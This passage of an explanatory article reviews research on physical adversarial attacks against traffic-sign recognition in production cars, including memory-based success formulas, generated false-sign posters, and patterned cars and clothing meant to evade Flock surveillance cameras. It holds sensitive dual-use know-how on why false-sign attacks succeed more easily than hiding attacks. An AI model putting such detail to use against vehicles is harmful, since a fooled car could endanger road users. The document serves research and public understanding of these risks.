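Three runs are also too few to say much about any one combination. An attack that fails all three times could have a true success rate of up to about 63%, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37%. Wang and colleagues argue that more attempts would probably not have changed the results, because they saw no variation within any combination. The pooled results support this argument better than the individual ones. The 28 unsuccessful combinations account for 84 failed runs, and if they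 all had the same success rate, it would be below about 4%. The researchers stopped at three runs because a full set already took over two hours per car, and the light would have changed too much in a longer session.

### How a car remembers a sign

While investigating the failures, the researchers found that three of the four cars keep a detected sign in memory. They parked the car, showed it a sign for 1 or 3 seconds and then hid the sign. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where it had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, but C1 never did. A speed limit appeared on the display when the car reached the spot, and in C2 a stop sign stayed on the display until the car had passed.

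Wang and colleagues call this kind of memory spatial memorization. An ordinary tracker drops an object after at most about three seconds without a detection.

Spatial memorization makes hiding attacks harder, because the system can store the sign in memory after detecting it just once. It makes appearing attacks easier, because they only have to work once. An attack's success against the model alone can therefore be a poor guide to its success against the whole system.

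#### From frame rates to system rates

Wang and colleagues derived two formulas for estimating system-level success from measurements on an ordinary detector. Let d be the distance from which the detector can find an unaltered sign, v the car's speed, and t the shortest detection time that puts a sign into memory. The car travels v·t metres in that time, so the approach contains

m = d / (v·t)

stretches in which the car could memorize the sign. To stay hidden, the sign has to escape detection in all of them. If the stretches are independent, the probability of this is the product of the probabilities for the individual stretches.

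Researchers usually measure success over n equal distance bands, with a rate fᵢ for each. Each band contains m/n of the stretches, so its rate enters the product m/n times, or d/(nvt) times. This gives the system-level rate for hiding attacks, SysHA:

SysHA = ∏ᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

For an appearing attack, fᵢ is the share of frames in which the detector reports the false sign. The attack fails only if it fails in every stretch, so the researchers multiply the failure rates and subtract the result from 1:

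SysAA = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

Their measurements of RP2, a white-box attack on a stop sign, against YOLO v2 show how much difference this makes. There are six bands of 5 metres, so n is 6 and d is 30 metres. At 25 mph (11.2 metres per second), the car travels 5.6 metres in the 0.5 seconds (t) it needs to memorize a sign. The exponent is 30 / (6 × 5.6), or about 0.89.

| Distance from the sign | Frames in which the sign is hidden | Rate after applying the exponent |
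|---|---|---|
| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 68% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 28% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 13% |
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 46% |
| Whole approach | 56.8% (average) | 1.1% (product) |

An attack that hides the sign in more than half of all frames would thus keep it out of memory in about 1% of approaches. An appearing attack with the same six rates would have a SysAA of 100%, because it would always work in the farthest band.

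The result depends heavily on t, which nobody outside the manufacturers knows. The experiments showed that one second is long enough, but the researchers did not test shorter times. They therefore averaged SysHA over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph and over values of t from 0.05 to 1 second, which gave 6.6% for RP2. The formula alone gives about 5% over the same range. The difference may arise because their calculation also averages the rates of neighbouring bands when a stretch covers more than one.

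By the same method, the hiding attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* fell from 87.1% to 45.1%, and Jia and colleagues' attack fell from 47.5% to 5.2%. The second comparison is somewhat unfair because Jia and colleagues designed their attack for speed-limit signs, and these measurements are for stop signs.

#### Why false signs have the advantage

When both attacks have the same success rate in every stretch, SysAA is at least as high as SysHA, because a hiding attack must work in all the stretches while an appearing attack has to work in only one. With five stretches and a rate of 50% in each, a hiding attack succeeds in 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of approaches, and an appearing attack succeeds in 1 − 0.5⁵, or 96.9%.

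The new measures can therefore reverse the ranking of two attacks. Wang and colleagues rebuilt both attacks from *Seeing isn't Believing* and tested them on the model used to design them. The hiding attack worked in about three times as many frames as the appearing attack, but its estimated success rate at the system level was 45.1%, compared with 87.6% for the appearing attack. On six other detectors, the estimates were 12.4% for hiding and 64.2% for appearing.

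An improvement can also look less useful when measured by SysAA than by the frame-level rate. When the researchers added the nested long- and short-range design from the same study to RP2, the average frame-level rate of RP2's false stop sign rose from under 70% to over 80%, but SysAA rose only from 98.2% to 100%.

Neither formula covers attacks that change a sign's meaning, such as McAfee's tape. If a car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work at the greatest distance from which the car can read the sign. If later readings replace earlier ones, an attack on a speed-limit sign has to work in the last few metres. Wang and colleagues did not test which rule the cars follow.

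#### A displayed sign can come too late

Both formulas measure what the car displays, which isn't always what matters for braking. They count a hiding attack as a failure even if the sign first appears when the car is too close to stop. At 25 mph, a car braking hard needs about 10 metres to stop, and leaving out the two nearest bands in the RP2 example raises the result from 1% to 19%. At 35 mph, it needs about 20 metres, and RP2 hid the sign in almost every frame beyond that distance. A car that relied on this detector would probably run the stop sign, even though its display would usually show the sign before the car reached the line.

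Appearing attacks have the opposite problem. SysAA counts a false stop sign as a success even if it is detected only at close range, when the car may pass the sign before it can react.

### Does memory explain the failures?

Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorization may be a major reason the attacks failed on real cars, but their results show that it can't be the only reason.

| Car | Remembers signs | Stop-sign combinations that worked | Speed-limit combinations that worked |
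|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | No | 0 of 6 | – |
| C2 | Yes | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Yes | – | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Yes | – | 0 of 6 |

C1 resisted every attack even though it has no such memory, so something else must have protected it. The simplest explanation is that the patterns did not transfer to its model. C2, the only car that any attack fooled, does have such a memory. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if memory were the main protection, but only one car lacks it, so the comparison can't show that memory makes no difference.

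The rule for judging success may also have contributed. An attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign before passing it. If a brief display was enough, an attack on C1 could fail even if the car remembered nothing.

The researchers support their explanation with tests on six research detectors that had not been used to design the patterns. The three hiding attacks succeeded in 39.1% of frames on average, but the average SysHA was 12.6%, fairly close to the 6.67% measured on the cars. However, they calculated SysHA for speeds of 25 to 35 mph and drove the cars at 5 mph, which gives a detector more time to find the sign. At 5 mph and with t = 0.5 seconds, the last 30 metres contain about 27 stretches instead of five. At that speed, the formula gives practically zero for the average per-frame success rates, so the similarity between 12.6% and 6.67% is weak evidence.

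By the same calculation, a pattern needs about a 97% chance of working in each of 27 independent stretches to keep a sign hidden throughout even half the time. The two patterns that fooled C2 kept the stop sign off the display in all six of their runs, so C2's model must have missed the sign almost continuously. Yet these attacks had transferred to research models only 18.9% and 46.1% of the time. Wang and colleagues also conclude that some commercial systems can be more vulnerable than research models. They suggest that the manufacturer may have tuned the system to avoid false alarms, or that the car may contain an older type of model, but they could not inspect the system to check.

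If the formula is right, the low test speed also makes hiding attacks look weaker than they would be on a road, because a car at 30 mph has only a sixth as much time to detect the sign as a car at 5 mph. Some patterns that failed at 5 mph might work at normal speeds, but nobody has repeated the test at those speeds.

#### Two assumptions in the formula

Multiplying the rates assumes that success in one stretch is independent of success in the next, but real misses tend to come in runs. Suppose an attack has a success rate of 50% in each of five stretches. It hides the sign for the whole approach 3% of the time if the stretches are independent, but 50% of the time if it always either works throughout an approach or fails throughout. This makes less difference for RP2, because its rate between 5 and 10 metres limits the result to about 13%, however strongly the stretches are correlated.

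The formula also treats the share of frames in which an attack works as the probability that it works for a whole stretch. Whether this is reasonable depends on how a car decides to memorize a sign. If the detector has an independent 50% chance of finding the sign in each frame, the formula uses 50% whatever the car's rule is. At 20 frames per second, half a second contains ten frames. A car that memorizes a sign only after ten detections in a row has a 0.1% chance of getting them in a given half-second, so the sign almost always stays hidden. If one detection is enough, the sign stays hidden in only 0.1% of half-seconds.

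SysHA and SysAA are therefore more useful for showing why averages over frames can mislead than for predicting what a particular car will do. A manufacturer could replace both assumptions with its own rule for storing signs, but outside researchers can only estimate that rule from what the car displays.

A stored map is unlikely to have affected the results, because no map contains temporary signs on a parking roof. On a public road, a car's map might include a stop sign that its camera misses. The researchers found no evidence in manuals or on company websites that any of the tested brands combine the camera with another source to recognise signs, but manuals may not describe everything the software does.

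Wang and colleagues reported their results to the manufacturers of all four cars. They don't say how the companies replied or whether C2's software has changed since.

### False signs on two more cars

If memory makes appearing attacks easier, tests on cars should show that attacks using false signs succeed much more often than attacks that hide real ones. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* reported such a result in November 2025. Two members of the 2024 team also worked on this study, so it is not fully independent.

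The researchers used a text-to-image model to generate pictures that a detector classifies as a road sign but that look to people more like graffiti or a logo. They designed the pictures using YOLO v5, printed them as posters 60 centimetres wide, and tested them on two unnamed production cars from different leading brands. They had no access to the cars' software when designing the pictures.

One target was a false speed limit of 5 km/h, and the other, used on only one of the cars, was a "Children Crossing" warning. The researchers placed the posters directly in front of the car or off to one side and drove past ten times in each arrangement, on a sunny afternoon. After every pass, they moved the car away and checked that its memory was clear, so that a success could not carry over to the next run. Someone in the back seat watched the display, and the false sign appeared in 97% of passes.

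The study does not state the total number of passes, but 29 out of 30 would fit the reported figure. It also does not report a test with a harmless poster of similar shape and colour. Such a test would show how much of the effect came from the optimisation and how much from the poster's resemblance to a sign, although few ordinary posters are likely to make a car display a limit of 5 km/h.

That resemblance seems to matter. In a separate digital test with stop signs, the researchers removed one feature at a time from the description given to the image generator. Without the text, only 19% of people asked recognised a stop sign, but the detector found one in 82% of images. Removing the octagonal shape instead reduced the detector's rate to 62%. People thus relied mainly on the word, while the detector relied more on shape and colour. A poster with a sign's outline and colours but a different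 picture in the middle exploits this difference.

The disguise is imperfect. In a user study of 121 people, 21% mistook the generated image for a real sign, and only 41% thought they might see such an image in daily life. A human driver would probably not obey the poster but might well notice it.

The researchers also use spatial memorization to interpret their other results. At night, their false stop sign fooled YOLO v5 in only 47.8% of frames. They write that it could still reach 100% at the system level, but they did not test this on a car at night. If the sign succeeded at the same rate in each of five independent stretches, SysAA would be 96%, and with fewer stretches it would be lower.

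The 97% rate for false signs and the 6.67% rate for hidden ones fit the idea that memory helps the first kind of attack and hinders the second. But the two studies used different cars, signs and methods of designing the pattern, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap. Testing both kinds of attack on the same cars, including one without memory, would separate the effect of memory from the effects of these differences.

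The researchers counted a pass as successful when the false sign appeared on the display, and they do not report whether either car slowed down. In a closed-loop simulation, their false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs, while the one from *Seeing isn't Believing* never did. On filmed posters, the older pattern worked only up to about 15 metres, and the researchers think the simulated car detected it too late to react. A false sign may therefore need to work from a distance to affect driving, even if a brief detection is enough to put it on the display.

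## What has been seen outside research

Researchers staged all the attacks described so far. There is much less evidence that anyone else has used an optimised pattern, one that a program has adjusted against a model until it works. Most of that evidence comes from people who sell such patterns or display them in public.

### The search for an incident

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, argue that people who attack machine-learning systems use simple tactics. They looked for counterexamples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI. At a conference in February 2023, they said they had found no evidence of a real incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient computation. Their answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)". The search covered only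 one database and is now more than three years old.

A crash caused by a pattern might be hard to recognise. If a car ran a stop sign that had stickers on it, investigators would need the pictures the car recorded and the version of the software it was running. They could then erase the stickers from copies of the pictures and run the software on both sets. If it detected the sign in time only when the stickers were erased, the stickers caused the miss. That still wouldn't prove intent, because ordinary graffiti can also confuse a detector. To show intent, investigators would have to compare the stickers with random ones of the same size, or find the design files on a suspect's computer.

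Evading a surveillance camera leaves even less evidence. According to the Czech article *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách*, from Centrum.cz, a car the software fails to detect gets no entry in the database, so nobody can search for it later or link it to other sightings. The operator would learn of the evasion only if a person watched the footage or another record placed the car there.

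### A patterned Toyota

A much-publicised case began on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a security conference in Las Vegas. Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional, covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a high-contrast pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock Safety. Thousands of American police agencies use Flock's cameras, which read number plates and log each vehicle's make, colour and distinguishing marks. Swearingen wants his project, noRecognition, to let people "opt out of being tracked", according to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern*.

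His program generates a pattern, tests it against detection software, and changes it if the software still recognises the object underneath. After about 31 million tests, Swearingen said, it had produced patterns that could defeat all 11 open-source detection models he had tried. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* explains that these tests were digital, with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models. The best result against one target, a detector extracted from a real camera, was 148 misses in 240 cases, or 61.7%. The project also reports 90% on YOLOv5. It has not shown one pattern that works against all 11 models.

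Swearingen said of the drive past the camera, "We proved it was effective," but the video of the car, made by the YouTube channel Donut Media, shows a less clear result. According to Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026), the camera detected the unwrapped car with over 90% confidence. It still detected the car with the pattern on the bodywork, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only after the team covered the windows too, which blocked the driver's view.

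The bodywork pattern's failure is surprising because the camera's threshold was high. Swearingen says the camera saves a picture only if its confidence that a vehicle is present is at least 75%, so the pattern had to lower the score by at most about 25 percentage points. The project's digital tests used a threshold of 25%, which required a much larger drop. The pattern may have lost most of its effect outside the digital tests, or the camera may have relied on parts that the pattern didn't cover. Carscoops mentions the wheels and the car's heat signature, and according to Bitdefender, Swearingen also found the wheels a challenge.

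Before the video came out, noRecognition had not published the camera's raw logs or an independent audit. Donut Media was the closest to an outside checker, but it worked with Swearingen on the test. Carscoops doesn't describe a run with a plain wrap over the body and windows. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much the pattern contributed, since any covering over the windows hides features that software might use to recognise a car.

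The accounts also differ on whether the camera saves an image of a patterned car. TechSpot says the car still appears in the footage, while Swearingen's remark about the threshold suggests that no picture is saved. If footage exists, the operator could search it again later with a detector trained on the pattern and find the car.

### Clothes and number plates

The patterned car was a demonstration, and noRecognition's products are T-shirts, hoodies and neck gaiters. Its crowdfunding campaign raised more than $40,000 against a goal of $5,000, according to Centrum.cz. Fast Company Middle East writes that the brand promises patterns "good enough to scramble 11 computer vision models". But a buyer wears one pattern at a time, and the project says none of its patterns reliably fools all eleven.

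An older Italian brand, Cap_able, sells clothes meant to make software detect a dog, a zebra or a giraffe. Biometric Update objected that Cap_able had supported its claim of protection from biometric surveillance by citing a different kind of algorithm. Labels such as "zebra" come from object detectors. Face-recognition systems compare faces, and a jumper that confuses an object detector leaves the wearer's face visible. Some laboratory garments did hide people from particular detectors, but those results don't apply to a different print sold for a different purpose.

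Protection can also stop working over time. In 2010 the artist Adam Harvey designed CV Dazzle, a set of hairstyles and make-up intended to defeat face detection. According to Assodigitale, he now warns that those looks no longer work. A customer could not easily notice such a change, because people can't see whether a surveillance camera has recognised them.

In *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier worries that these clothes are "mostly security theater", which makes people feel safer without protecting them. A critic he quotes says that "none of these products are tried and tested" but values them as a visible sign of resistance, which they can be even if they don't fool any system.

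Others have tried to confuse the software that reads number plates. Benn Jordan, who appears in Donut Media's video, makes adversarial stickers for plates. Carscoops says they are far less obvious than a wrapped car and calls them a "potential loophole", which is weaker evidence than a test result. Max Harari has optimised a grey pattern for the frame around a plate. According to The Blaze, he wants it to "suppress detection" while people can still read the plate. Checking whether it does would require testing it on real plate readers at several distances, with a plain frame for comparison.

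Tom's Guide's *This Hacker Fools License Plate Readers with Fashion* describes a cruder method. The designer Kate Rose printed clothes with pictures of number plates, some of which spell out the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. A plate reader that picks up the text is working as intended, except that the text is on a dress instead of a car. The pictures need no optimisation because they resemble real plates, just as the projected pedestrians that made a Tesla brake resembled real people. Rose's clothes are meant to add false entries to a database, whereas Harari's frame is meant to keep a true one out.

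#### What the law forbids

Legislators have paid more attention to plates than to bodywork. Bitdefender notes that obscuring a plate is already illegal and leaves open whether a patterned car body could become an offence. For more on Jordan's stickers, Carscoops refers readers to its December 2025 report on a Florida number-plate law. A law against interfering with cameras would cover adversarial stickers, but one that protects only human legibility might not, because a police officer may still be able to read a plate that software misreads.

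According to Centrum.cz, no Czech rule directly forbids an adversarial pattern on a car's bodywork, but the owner has to register a change of colour within ten days. Nothing may cover the plate or make it harder to read. Front side windows must let through at least 70% of the light. A driver could probably use the version of the Yaris wrap that the camera still detected, but not a version that blocked the front windows.

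### Attacks without a pattern

People who object to Flock's cameras have found simpler ways to defeat them. *Amid intense backlash, people are vandalizing Flock surveillance cameras* (Anderson, 2026) describes a man in Crystal, Minnesota, who walks to a busy street a few times a week and uses a long roof rake to hold a sign in front of the camera. His method works on any camera and any software, and he can see that the view is blocked. It protects every passing driver, rather than just the one car that a patterned wrap might protect, but only while he stands there.

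In 2023, activists in San Francisco immobilised some driverless taxis by putting an ordinary traffic cone on the bonnet, and posted videos of the stationary cars.

In a military example, Russian forces have parked bombers with car tyres on their wings. In 2024 a US Central Command official said that tyres can keep computer-vision models from recognising an aircraft. This explains why the tyres might work, but it isn't evidence that they have ever made a missile miss. RAND, an American research organisation, argues that the US Department of Defense should judge adversarial attacks by whether an enemy could feasibly carry them out and what effect they would have. Tyres do well on feasibility because the people placing them don't need to know which model the missile uses.

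### Do attackers need optimised patterns?

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, raised the general objection that attackers may have easier options than adversarial examples. It argued that researchers should start with a real system and ask what an attacker would want from it, what the attacker could change, and whether there was an easier way. For example, knocking over a stop sign is easier than altering it to fool a model, and it works against every model, in any light and from any angle.

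Some invented numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that designing a working sticker takes 200 hours, putting it on a sign takes 15 minutes, and covering a sign with a bag takes 5 minutes. For a single sign, the sticker takes about 200 hours in total and the bag takes 5 minutes. If the attacker uses the same design on 1,000 signs, the design time falls to 12 minutes per sign and the total to 27 minutes, still about five times as long as the bag takes. Sharing the design among many people also reduces the design time per sign, but each person still has to visit a sign. The calculation also assumes that the design works, and designs rarely did in the 2024 tests on four car models.

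Gilmer and colleagues made a similar point about the adversarial spectacle frames. An impostor at a guarded checkpoint would prefer a good prosthetic mask, which could fool the guard as well as the software. They also described real attacks on machine-learning systems. Spammers craft images to get past filters, and people who illegally stream pay-per-view boxing crop the picture or film a television screen to escape copyright detection. These attackers make large, obvious changes because their audience doesn't mind. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need an altered input that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and found no compelling example.

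A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues data from its live phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify some 9,000 pages, and experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks known for decades.

They also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners submitted theirs last. Both teams relied on their own expertise. The number of queries is therefore a poor measure of the human time an attack takes, which research papers on these attacks had generally left out. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude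 that attackers choose the strategy that works with the fewest resources and that defenders should prioritize the likeliest threats.

#### Evasions that nobody records

The phishing data include only pages that the detector could not classify with confidence. They leave out any page that it confidently classified as harmless, which is the result a skilled attacker would aim for. Simple tricks were common in the uncertain cases, but the study can't show that successful attacks rarely use sophisticated ones. The incident database has a similar gap, because people can report only the attacks they notice.

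The evidence also comes from phishing and spam, where an attacker can send thousands of variants and see which get through. With a sign or a shirt, each trial requires a new print and an encounter with a camera that gives no feedback. This makes guessing harder, and may favour either a bag or a pattern designed beforehand on a computer. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients, but it covers computer networks, not cameras.

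An attacker can also optimise without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best. According to TechSpot, Swearingen's program also works by repeated trials. So even if the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper is literally true, real attackers might still use optimised patterns.

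Research can also make an attack easy for others to carry out. For example, anyone who had read about McAfee's strip of black tape could have copied it without a computer.

#### Preparing early or waiting

These gaps support the case for preparing before attacks are common. Cars stay on the road for many years, and the first successful attack on one could kill someone. But Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender who can wait has a significant advantage. Once attackers commit to a method that doesn't depend on the defender's model, the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns private for this reason, and his project also sells garments with one-off patterns.

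Waiting to prepare is more reasonable for a company that reads number plates than for a carmaker, because the company can update its software after missing some cars. Preparing early also has drawbacks. Gilmer and colleagues doubt the value of a sign classifier that resists faint changes but does worse on ordinary signs. A car that copes safely with a missing stop sign is protected against a bag or sticker that hides the sign, but not against a false sign or an altered speed limit.

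### When a pattern is worth the trouble

An optimised pattern makes most sense when the attacker cares about something other than cost, such as deniability. A bag over a stop sign is plainly deliberate, but stickers can pass for graffiti, and the person who put them there can claim to have meant nothing by it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack may offer this advantage and may also be usable for longer before anyone detects it. A sign that people can still read may stay up for months because drivers have less reason to report it than a bagged one, and it would affect only the cars whose software it fools.

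An attacker who wants to discredit one manufacturer or harm one kind of vehicle might alter the sign rather than remove it, because removing it endangers every driver at the junction. But the attacker would need a pattern that works on one particular model, and would have to test it on the car beforehand.

Privacy is the strongest reason to use an adversarial pattern, because the simple alternatives are worse. Covering a number plate is illegal, a mask attracts attention, and nobody can hold a sign in front of every camera in a city. A printed hoodie is easy to wear and doesn't damage the camera. The main difficulty is that the pattern has to work on every camera the wearer passes, including those running software that only its maker has seen.

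A pattern that hides someone from software can make them easier for people to find. Carscoops remarks that the wrapped Yaris would stand out among a million other cars. A one-off garment has the same problem, because a witness can describe it and an operator with one clear picture of it can search for that print.
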